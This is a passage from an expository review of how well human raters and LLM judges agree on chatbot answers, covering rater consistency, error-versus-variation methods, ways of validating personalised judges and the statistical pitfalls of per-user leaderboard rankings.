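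Raters can agree more closely when they score the same items a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. This doesn't show that their original differences were mistakes, because the researchers had picked many of the texts for their large initial gaps, some of more than 50 points. A large gap is often partly due to chance, with one person scoring too high and the other too low, and chance errors like these don't usually repeat. The scores would therefore have moved together to some extent even if neither annotator had learned anything. The same problem arises when raters reconsider only their most unusual verdicts, since some of those verdicts will look less unusual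 the second time for purely statistical reasons.

How stable a judgment looks also depends on which part of it is measured. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the plot. Months later the expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was nearly the same each time, but it began one step earlier or later. A simple agreement score would count most of those labels as inconsistent, even though the expert's reading of the story had hardly changed. The study covered only one reader and three texts, so it can't show how common this is, but something similar could happen to a rater who uses the same criteria twice and starts from a different idea of what a 5 means.

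In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people judged twice how much each section of 50 papers contributed, and their rankings were more repeatable than their exact scores. For a personalised judge, this is a reason to test rankings separately from scores, because a rater whose scores drift from week to week may still have a steady view of which answer is better.

### Giving reasons and checking them later

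Repeating a choice shows whether it is stable, but not whether the rater would defend it. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used two rounds to test whether raters would defend their choices. Their dataset's name, VariErr, stands for variation versus error.

Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence was true, false or undetermined given the first. They could choose more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the reasons, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. They were not told who had written each reason.

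A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. When people give different labels and still accept them, the disagreement counts as legitimate variation. Each person judges their own labels, so a minority label isn't wrong just because other people reject it.

An annotator clearly made a mistake on one pair of sentences. The first sentence said that some unnamed people had made little effort to convert the locals to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The second said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. The annotator marked the second sentence as true but gave a reason about a speaker who "does not understand", which has nothing to do with Jesuits. In the second round, all four annotators rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it.

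In another pair, the first sentence said that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. The annotator later rejected that reason, presumably after noticing that a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum, but two colleagues accepted it. The label is an error under the main rule, although it would have stood if the decision had been left to the majority of the other annotators.

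The annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons (89%). Counting each label once per pair of sentences, they had given 878 labels. For 129 of these (about 15%), no annotator who had given the label still supported it. Removing the errors raised agreement between the annotators, measured by alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Mistakes had therefore caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. An average of 1.5 labels per pair were still supported by at least one annotator who had given them.

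Agreement rose further, to 0.69, when the researchers kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Discarding whatever colleagues reject will raise agreement in any group, so the rise isn't evidence that the discarded labels were mistakes. Some may reflect a considered minority view.

In the second round, each annotator saw everyone's reasons for a pair of sentences together, so we can't tell whether people who withdrew a label had spotted their own slip, learned something from a colleague or given in to the apparent majority. The difference matters for modelling an individual. A study could separate these cases by having people review their own reasons before seeing the others'. Asking for a fresh label would also help, since a person can reject a badly written reason and still stand by the choice.

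If the procedure were applied to chatbot answers, Ines would explain why she chose the brief kettle answer, then see that explanation again a month later alongside Tom's and Farah's. If she still accepts "I only wanted to know what to do", there are good grounds for training a personalised judge on that preference. But the procedure takes a lot of time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

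### What people disagree about

It takes less effort to examine disputed cases and identify why people disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. Annotators had clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers studied 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each to check whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6 on each dataset.

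The table gives the main causes. A pair can have several, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
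| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Thoughtful people could prefer either answer. The findings give good reason to doubt the usual practice of treating the losing votes as noise.

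They don't show how many of the votes were mistakes, however. The category in the last row covers errors made by the chatbots, such as invented facts or garbled text. Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators may overlook such errors or differ about how much they matter. The category therefore includes both annotators' mistakes, when they miss an error, and their opinions, when they see it and consider it trivial. The earlier claim by Xu and colleagues that plain error explains fewer than a quarter of the disputes seems to rest on a misreading of this row.

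The list also has no category for raters' mistakes. If a tired annotator clicks on the wrong necklace answer, the researchers see a split vote on two answers of very different length, and will probably code the cause as length. Their method identifies how the answers differ, and readers have to guess that this difference caused the split vote. Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons or had them choose again. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that much of the disagreement comes from personal taste, but their percentages can't be used to estimate the error rate.

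The same gap limits their new type of reward model. It predicts the range of scores that different people might give an answer, instead of a single score, and it was better than standard models at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. A developer can infer from a wide range that people will probably disagree, but not whether they will disagree because they want different things or because the question is confusing.

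### One shared truth or several

For some tasks it is better to ask whether there is any individual standard to find. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose to decide this from the task itself. If people disagree about how often a name occurs in a document, somebody has miscounted, but people who disagree about whether a remark is sexist are drawing on their own beliefs and experience, and that disagreement is worth keeping. Some tasks, such as describing an unclear photograph, fall in between, and good instructions help but can't settle every case. This is a sensible start, but ratings of chatbot answers rarely belong to one type. A score for the kettle answers reflects both whether the method is safe and whether the reader enjoys an explanation of limescale, so a developer would have to sort the criteria one by one.

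Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test instead, which they applied to VariErr. It predicts whether a person reviewing somebody's label in the second round will accept it:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + author + reviewer + author-reviewer pair

The test compares how much each term after the constant varies from case to case. If the item term varies most, some items confuse everyone and people otherwise behave alike. That suggests one shared truth, which pooled labels can approximate. If the author and pair terms vary most, it matters more who wrote the label and who is reading it. A large pair term means that certain people regularly accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, as if they belonged to different schools of interpretation. Chew and colleagues then recommend modelling individuals or groups.

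| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Author-reviewer pair | 0.23 |
| Author | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to individual truths, but their figures are less clear. Under their formal rule, individual truths require the author and pair terms to be much larger than the item term, and here they are much smaller. The largest term is the reviewer's, which reflects how readily a person accepts labels in general. A developer can correct for this leniency with one number per person, without modelling anyone's interpretation. The pair term makes up only about a tenth of the total, and some of it may not reflect shared interpretation. In four of the 16 pairs, people reviewed their own labels, and they may find their own reasoning especially convincing. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much people vary.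 A mixture of shared and individual standards seems the safest reading.

In a second analysis, Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected the reason for it. The rate of such errors varied a lot between the four people but hardly at all between items. Some of them may have worked more carelessly, or some may have found it easier to admit a mistake. The odds that a person departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but people were less likely to reject their own reasons on those items. Considered disagreement would produce this pattern. However, the researchers had classed an item as ambiguous if reviewers accepted more than one label for it, so a link with both results was partly built into the definition.

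The framework includes a term for occasion-specific error, but Chew and colleagues couldn't estimate it properly from VariErr because nobody labelled the same item twice. They scored each original label in two ways and treated the scores as two trials. The first score compared the label with the consensus, and the second also considered whether the annotator still accepted the reason for it. The difference between the scores depends on the scoring rule and is weak evidence of whether a person would choose the same label on another day. The researchers call for datasets in which more people label the same items repeatedly.

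### Mistakes that repeat

A consistent mistake passes most of these tests. One version of the detailed kettle answer recommends adding bleach to the vinegar. If Farah skims past that line both today and next month, her choices agree. The decomposition then includes her mistake in her stable preference, or in the item effect if nearly everybody skims past the line. More ratings make the estimate of the mistake more precise. The accuracy ceiling also rises, because a judge can learn to predict a consistent mistake.

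The test by Chew and colleagues could make such a mistake look like a point of view. Tom skims too, so he and Farah would accept each other's reasons for choosing the dangerous answer, while a careful reader would reject them. This would increase the pair term. Chew and colleagues warn about this problem, giving the example of two annotators who agree because they both rely on how many words two sentences share.

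Stricter rules don't necessarily help. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who wrote very detailed instructions to get consistent labels for violence on television. The annotators agreed well, but the instructions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Replacing people with a more consistent model may not help either. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its own judgments of papers more reliably than people did, but the researchers caution that a model can reproduce the same bias on every run.

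VariErr's second round has the best chance of catching a repeated mistake, because people see each other's reasons. If a careful reader has written that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas, Farah will presumably withdraw her choice. She has no reason to stop liking explanations, though, and may well ask for the same detailed answer without the bleach. If she changes her mind about something after learning a relevant fact, it was probably a mistake. Any preference she keeps is at least one she holds knowingly, though a stable bias, such as being impressed by length, could also survive.

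When collecting ratings, a developer could tell raters about a checked fact and ask them to choose again. Some raters should instead get an irrelevant comment of the same length, so that the developer can measure how many people change their answer merely because someone questioned it. The developer also needs someone who knows which facts matter. If no one involved knows what happens when bleach is mixed with vinegar, Farah will keep choosing the dangerous answer, and each repeat rating will make that choice look more like her considered view.

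## How can we check that a judge speaks for the person?

A developer who has built a judge to imitate Farah can check it most directly by comparing its verdicts with hers. But she may be hard to reach, or may exist only as a profile assembled from old posts, so researchers often settle for third-person evaluation by people who have only read a description of her. A judge can do very well on this check and still do badly when its verdicts are compared with Farah's own.

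### Agreeing with outsiders but not with Farah

Suppose Farah's profile describes a busy person renting a first flat. Farah, three outsiders who have read the profile, and a judge each compare ten pairs of answers to household questions, with one brief and one detailed answer in each pair.

| Pairs | Farah | Majority of the outsiders | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Detailed | Brief | Brief |
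| 7 | Detailed | Detailed | Brief |
| 8 | Brief | Detailed | Detailed |
| 9 and 10 | Brief | Brief | Brief |

The judge agrees with the outsiders on nine pairs out of ten and with Farah on two. The outsiders and the judge both relied on the profile, which doesn't mention that Farah likes explanations.

With only two options, the judge's rate of agreement with Farah can differ from the outsiders' rate by at most the share of pairs on which the judge and the outsiders disagree. Here the outsiders match Farah on 30% of pairs and the judge disagrees with the outsiders on 10%, so the judge must match her on between 20% and 40%. A judge that agrees closely with outsiders therefore predicts the user about as well as they do, and that agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the outsiders are accurate.

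*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely outsiders' ratings of a conversation match the user's own. In the study, 39 crowd workers chatted with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, either about an emotional experience or about an encyclopedia topic, and rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Three outsiders then read 96 of the 314 conversations and answered the same questions as if they were the users. The outsiders' average liking scores correlated with the users' scores at only 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the encyclopedia ones. One user, who was excited about moving house, gave the conversation a 1, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

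Some of this gap is noise, since the outsiders barely agreed with each other (alpha was below 0.25 on every question). But they also seem to have missed something users cared about. Users tended to like a conversation more if they felt the chatbot's style resembled their own. The outsiders' ratings of that resemblance had no positive relation to the users' ratings in the emotional conversations and almost none in the others.

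Numaya and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the resemblance. In the encyclopedia conversations, its scores correlated at 0.47 with how much the outsiders liked the conversation and at 0.27 with how much the users did. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's closeness to outsiders, because their ratings were averages of three people, which are easier to predict than one person's rating.

### Three raters standing in for fifty users

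In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared model judges with people at each step of personalising an answer. Most of the conversations came from WildChat, a public ChatGPT dataset that identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses. Three workers recruited through the research site Prolific gave the human verdicts in place of the users.

Llama 3.3 70B first built a profile of each user by reading their conversations and listing lasting attributes, such as being a Java developer. The raters doubted or rejected 1,225 of these attributes, and more than half of the problems were overgeneralisations. For example, the model might conclude from one translation request that somebody was learning French. Outsiders who judge answers from an unchecked profile may therefore have basic facts about the user wrong, quite apart from the user's taste.

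Next, the raters and five models decided which attributes should affect the answer to a new question. Each rater marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with each other (average kappa 0.60) more than the raters did (0.43), but agreement between models and raters was 0.30. A developer who only compared the model judges with each other would have missed their lower agreement with the raters.

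Finally, they compared a generic answer with one that used the relevant attributes. A score of 1 meant a strong preference for the generic answer, 5 a strong preference for the personalised one, and 3 no preference.

| Who rated | Average score | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 3.18 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
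| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The human raters found the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, and every model judge favoured personalisation more than they did. Among the open-weight judges, Gemma and Qwen correlated very poorly with people, but Llama had the highest correlation of any judge. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that open-weight judges in general correlated very poorly. Llama also overrated personalised answers the most, and a developer who looked only at correlation would have picked it.

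Part of the inflation came from answers that openly mention the user's attributes, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight judges scored such answers higher than answers that didn't mention the attributes. Human raters' scores for the two kinds of answer differed by only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to the human raters, scoring open mentions 0.07 points lower, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models). Claude mentioned attributes in only 5% of its answers.

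Correcting every judge until its difference is 0.03 would be a mistake, because an average near zero can arise when nobody minds open mentions or when one rater likes them and another finds them intrusive. If Ines finds them intrusive, a judge that speaks for her should penalise them, perhaps as heavily as Claude does. Zhang and colleagues accept that the user should ideally judge the answer.

### Can judges tell when an answer ignores the user?

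An outsider can easily recognise some failures of personalisation. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges recognise them too in *PERSEVALBENCH*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 403 long conversations with invented users, each ending in a request. For each request, it wrote one answer that used the history properly and one with a deliberate error.

In one conversation, a mother choosing a gym explains that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, and later asks whether the child could use the gym's nutrition station. The faulty answer recommends the station without mentioning the allergy, which is under-personalisation. The opposite error, over-personalisation, is using information that doesn't apply, such as citing a user's rule about concerts when recommending a restaurant. A third group of errors includes giving a preference the wrong weight and relying on one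 the user has since changed.

The judge reads the history and one answer, and decides whether the answer uses the history correctly, too little or too much. Two graduate students did the same for 100 of the conversations. The table compares them with Kimi K2.5, which recognised the most errors of the four models with published results. (Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but left its separate results out of the public version.)

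| | Human average | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-personalised answers recognised | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| Over-personalised answers recognised | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Other errors recognised | 81.3% | 70.8% |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged (false alarms) | 5.5% | 26.0% |

People were far better than Kimi at noticing that an answer had ignored something important. Kimi recognised more over-personalised answers, but it also raised false alarms on about a quarter of the correct ones. Recognition rates mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a judge that always answers "too much" would recognise 67.7% of the errors across the whole benchmark, slightly more than Kimi's 66.5%, while also flagging every correct answer.

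The models often noticed a fault but misidentified it, labelling 26.6% of the under-personalised answers as using too much of the history. The main difficulty was deciding how the relevant messages should affect the answer, since highlighting those messages helped only slightly. The models did much better when they saw the correct and faulty answers side by side, picking the correct one 89% of the time. When they scored the answers separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in only 63% of pairs. So a judge that passes a test on pairs still needs a separate test before a developer relies on its individual scores.

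This benchmark tests whether a judge can apply what a user has said, which any personalised judge needs to do. It can't show whether a judge knows a user's taste, because the users are invented and the designers decided which answers were correct. This limitation hardly matters for a peanut allergy, but it matters more when a user says she would prefer a female doctor "if possible", since people who say this differ in how long they would wait for one. The models recognised fewer errors on such questions of degree than on clear-cut ones.

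### What 90% agreement means

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) report a much higher figure. They built user profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky and trained chatbots to personalise their answers. GPT-OSS-120B judged the chatbots' answers to questions from URS Bench, a collection of real people's questions to chatbots. To check the judge, nine computer-science graduate students read a question, a profile and two answers, then chose the more personalised and useful answer. Over 419 such judgments, the judge agreed with the students' majority 90.14% of the time (kappa 0.80).

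This is good evidence that the judge can replace graduate students who read profiles. But the people described in the profiles never gave verdicts, and the questions came from a separate dataset rather than from them. By the rule above, the judge's accuracy would be within about ten percentage points of the students' accuracy, which nobody measured. If the students were as accurate as the crowd workers who read survey respondents' profiles for Dong and colleagues (63%), the judge would be right about 53% to 73% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the tasks differ.

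Some of the pairs may also have had one obviously better answer, as in PRISM, because the answers came from two small models before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised one model's average score from 5.59 to 7.27 out of 10. The profiles were fairly faithful, with 88% of their claims supported by the person's posts, but even an accurate profile can suffer from persona sparsity.

A judge can agree with outside annotators more often than those annotators agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. Two model judges matched the annotators' ratings 59% of the time on average, while pairs of annotators matched each other 47% of the time. With ties excluded, the figures were 76% and 65%, but none of these four figures measures agreement with the user.

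A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people a developer asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers weren't rating at random, because their pooled ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. Readers therefore need to know whose ratings a judge was compared with to interpret an agreement figure.

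### The AltRA-Test

A developer who wants to replace one of several human raters with a model needs a rule for deciding whether the model is good enough. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose one based on how well the raters agree. It needs at least three human ratings per item, but the same people don't have to rate every item. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
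2. Draw three human ratings for each sampled item and calculate their agreement, R_h, usually with Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three ratings at random with the model's rating and calculate the agreement again, R_m.
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h). The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

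If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so a round counts in the model's favour if the mixed panel's alpha is above 0.34. Repeating the rounds guards against passing a model because of a lucky selection of items.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. On a set of photographs with known labels, nine setups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups passed.

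The test measures whether a model preserves what the raters have in common, so it is a poor guide to individuals. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different standards. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even if it was somewhat less consistent than the group's members. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it imitated the smaller group very accurately. A perfect imitation of Ines would probably fail for the same reason if most of the other raters shared Tom's taste.

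Developers can run the test within each group instead. On a dataset in which 123 people rated conversations for safety, four models passed when everyone's ratings were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures were narrow, though, and a model is more likely to fail a test by chance when it is tested on 13 groups.

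The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed below that. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. For most of the experts' ratings of business ideas, agreement is well below 0.2, so a pass there would mean very little.

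In principle, a developer could treat one person as a group. If Ines rated each item three times on different days, the test would show whether the judge's rating agrees with hers about as well as another of her own would. Omar and colleagues don't try this. Testing 100 items this way would take about 300 ratings, and any scores Ines repeated from memory would make the judge look worse than it is.

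### The minimum evidence

To check that a judge speaks for Ines, the developer needs at least a set of held-out verdicts from her, meaning verdicts not used to build the judge, choose its examples or adjust its prompt. She should choose the answer she would want to receive, as participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the instructions were worded to avoid presenting the more personalised answer as the better one.

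The developer should then compare the judge with simple predictors fitted to the same person, and with an accuracy ceiling estimated from how consistently that person repeats their choices. Suppose Ines judges 100 held-out pairs, choosing either the brief or the detailed answer each time, and makes the same choice in 80% of them when she judges them again later.

| Predictor | Agreement with Ines |
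|---|---|
| Aggregate judge | 58% |
| Same judge with Tom's examples | 61% |
| Always "brief", her most common verdict | 65% |
| Judge personalised to Ines | 75% |
| Estimated ceiling | 80% to 89% |

The judge beats the aggregate judge by 17 points, but most of that lead could come from picking brief answers, which Ines usually prefers. A fairer baseline is always guessing "brief", which the judge beats by ten points. Even that lead isn't conclusive, because if the judge chose the detailed answer on 30 pairs and was right on 20, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. With twice as many pairs and the same rates, that would fall to between 1% and 2%. For a judge that gives scores, the equivalent baseline is always guessing the person's usual score.

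Developers should report these results for each person, not just on average. The PERSONAJUDGE study came close to this standard, but it had no repeated choices, so it couldn't use them to estimate a ceiling. At its raters' pace of just under a minute per verdict, 200 held-out choices and 100 repeats would take each person almost five hours.

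## Do people rank models differently from the public leaderboard?

A public leaderboard gives each model one score for everybody. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the formula behind Arena's ranking assumes that one model's chance of beating another doesn't depend on who is voting. If Ines and Farah would rank different models first, no single list can be right for both. But finding out whether people's rankings differ takes many votes from each person, and very few visitors to Arena cast more than a handful.

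### Rankings for 115 voters

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for the most active voters in a public set of 33,000 Arena conversations. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from the research group that started Arena, the votes date from April to June 2023 and cover 20 models. Of the 13,383 users, 115 had cast at least 25 votes. They had asked an average of 59 different questions each, with a range from 25 to 380. (The dataset's description, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, counts 13,000 internet addresses, so a "user" could be a household or an office.)

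The researchers ranked the models separately for each user, with two methods. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all of a user's votes at once. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at 1000 and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote:

points moved = 32 × (1 − the winner's predicted chance of winning)

A win over an equally rated model is worth 16 points. The researchers then compared each user's ranking with the global ranking using Spearman's correlation, leaving out models the user had never seen.

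| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the global order | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 80 of 115 | 108 of 115 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's, and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. They attribute the gap between the two methods to Bradley-Terry being more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths users' rankings towards the aggregate, so people may differ even more than the 0.43 suggests.

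### How different would identical voters look?

A low correlation can result from too few votes rather than unusual taste. With 59 votes, each comparing two of the 20 models, a model appears about six times on average. A model the user would prefer half the time will often win two or four of its six votes instead of three. The measured win rate is typically off by about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between most of these models.

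A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a user who shares the crowd's preferences exactly, so that each model has the same true chance of winning with this user as with everyone else. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of s and each model appears n times, the correlation between the user's observed win rates and the true ones should be about

s / √(s² + 0.25/n)

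where 0.25 is the variance of a single vote between equal models. With s = 0.12, the results are:

| Votes cast | Comparisons per model | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.83 |

So a user with no personal taste at all would seem to agree only moderately with the leaderboard after 59 votes.

This calculation is illustrative, not a re-analysis of the data. It treats each question as one vote, uses simple win rates in place of Elo scores, and assumes that votes are independent, that all models appear equally often and that the global ranking is exact. The value of 0.12 is also an assumption, but a reasonable one. The ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) run from 826 for LLaMA 13B to 1227 for GPT-4, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.14, depending on how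 one counts ties. At 59 votes, standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14 give expected correlations of 0.44 and 0.56.

The observed Elo average of 0.43 is a little below the 0.50 expected at 59 votes if users share the crowd's tastes. But a few very active users raise the average number of votes, so most of the 115 probably cast fewer than 59, and at 40 votes the expected figure is 0.43. Differences in taste therefore aren't needed to explain the average, though the exact match is a coincidence. Such differences could still exist, because a user with 59 votes whose true win rates correlated at 0.85 with the crowd's would also be expected to show about 0.43.

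The wide spread of correlations is slightly better evidence that users' preferences really differ. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.26. If all users had the same preferences, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of perhaps 0.15 to 0.2 with 20 models, and unequal numbers of votes would increase it further.

Gârbacea and colleagues report no comparable test. They checked whether the average correlation differed from zero, and whether each user's ranking was distinguishable from a random one. A user whose ranking is distinguishable from random agrees with the crowd to some extent, but a user whose ranking isn't may have cast too few votes to tell. A better test would keep the pairs of models that each user saw, draw new votes from the crowd's win rates and repeat the analysis. If the average correlation for these simulated users were also 0.43, the original average would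 not be evidence that users have personal rankings.

### Why Elo and Bradley-Terry disagree

The Bradley-Terry average of 0.04 is not much stronger evidence than the Elo result, because both come from the same votes. The Elo rankings agree with the global order far more than chance would allow, so the votes must contain information about that order, and the Bradley-Terry rankings have lost almost all of it. With enough data, the two methods hardly differ. When Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, Chiang and colleagues found that the rankings were "almost the same".

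The most likely cause of the gap is the small number of votes per user. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, explain that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. If a model has won all its comparisons, no chain leads to it, and its score grows without limit. Jonas's weights had the same problem after a single choice. One remedy is to give every model an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against an average opponent.

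The table shows how the methods would score two models that have faced only average opponents, in points above the average.

| Record | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with the imaginary votes | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win out of 1 | No limit | 120 | 16 |
| 8 wins out of 10 | 241 | 191 | 68 to 88, depending on the order of the votes |

Plain Bradley-Terry ranks a model with one lucky win and no losses first, which Elo avoids because a single vote can't move a score by more than 32 points. Gârbacea and colleagues describe a plain Bradley-Terry fit, without the imaginary votes. Even so, a fall almost to zero is surprising, since a model that wins all its comparisons with a user is usually good, so the fitting itself may need checking.

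The paper's explanation for the higher Elo correlation doesn't work. Each user's Elo scores come only from that user's votes, so the method can't smooth them towards the crowd's ranking. The common starting score of 1000 keeps the models' scores close together, but it doesn't favour models the crowd likes.

### Predicting a user's ranking

The topics and writing style of a user's questions partly predict how that user rates models, which suggests that the personal rankings are not pure noise. Gârbacea and colleagues trained neural networks to make this prediction on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. They compared the networks with a baseline that gave all 18 the average ratings of the training users. The networks reduced the average error from 0.688 to 0.450 standard deviations for Elo ratings (35%) and from 0.510 to 0.450 for Bradley-Terry ratings (12%).

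The researchers chose the design of each network by its error on the same 18 users, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The average is also a weaker baseline than it looks, because they measured absolute error, which the median minimises. They trained the Elo network with a loss close to absolute error, so if the ratings are skewed, it could beat the average without learning anything about individuals. Rerunning the test with each user's topics and style swapped for another user's would show how much of the gain comes from information about the individual.

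An accurate prediction also might not reflect taste. Someone who mostly asks for code may rank the models differently because some write worse code. A leaderboard for that person's questions would be useful, but an aggregate judge could produce it.

### Pooling voters into groups

Researchers can make up for the shortage of votes by pooling votes from people who have something in common. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. But closely matched models swap ranks easily, so these shifts don't necessarily mean that tastes differ much.

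In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) grouped about 89,000 Arena votes by language, task and time, and fitted a ranking to each group. Grok 4 ranked in the global top five but last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic. Grouping votes by language widened the gap between the highest and lowest scores about a hundredfold. They took this as a sign that people who share a language agree with each other.

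However, some groups had as few as 50 votes, or fewer than two comparisons per model, so the larger gaps may come from the same runaway scores as before. If the gap grew from 200 points to 20,000, the top model's odds of beating the bottom one would be 10^50 to one, which no small set of votes could justify. Random groups of votes had much smaller gaps, but this counts against that explanation only if those groups were equally small. The dataset also doesn't identify voters, so it can't show how much individuals within a group differ.

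### Estimating how much tastes vary

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate how widely tastes vary across Arena's users, then simulate people with those tastes. They don't try to rank the models for any real person. Their data are 128,317 comparisons in English from 2024 and 2025, involving 105 models.

They describe each answer by 13 features, such as its length and whether it contains tables, emoji or links. A language model, GLM 5.2, also scores its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. In simplified form, the value of an answer to a user is

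value = style features × the user's tastes
 + model attributes × the user's tastes
 + the model's general appeal
 − cost of inaccuracy × the user's accuracy weight

The attributes of each model are its benchmark score, how much text it can take in at once and whether it reasons before answering. A user's tastes can also shift with the question. If the user doesn't reject both answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of choosing each one, based on the two answers' values. The researchers assume that tastes follow bell curves across users, with the curve for the accuracy weight cut off at zero. They look for the averages and spreads that best explain the votes.

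It can be hard to measure how much people's tastes differ without knowing who cast which vote. For example, two answers might be equally good, except that only one contains a link. Each answer would get half the votes if nobody cared about links, but also if half the users loved links and the other half hated them.

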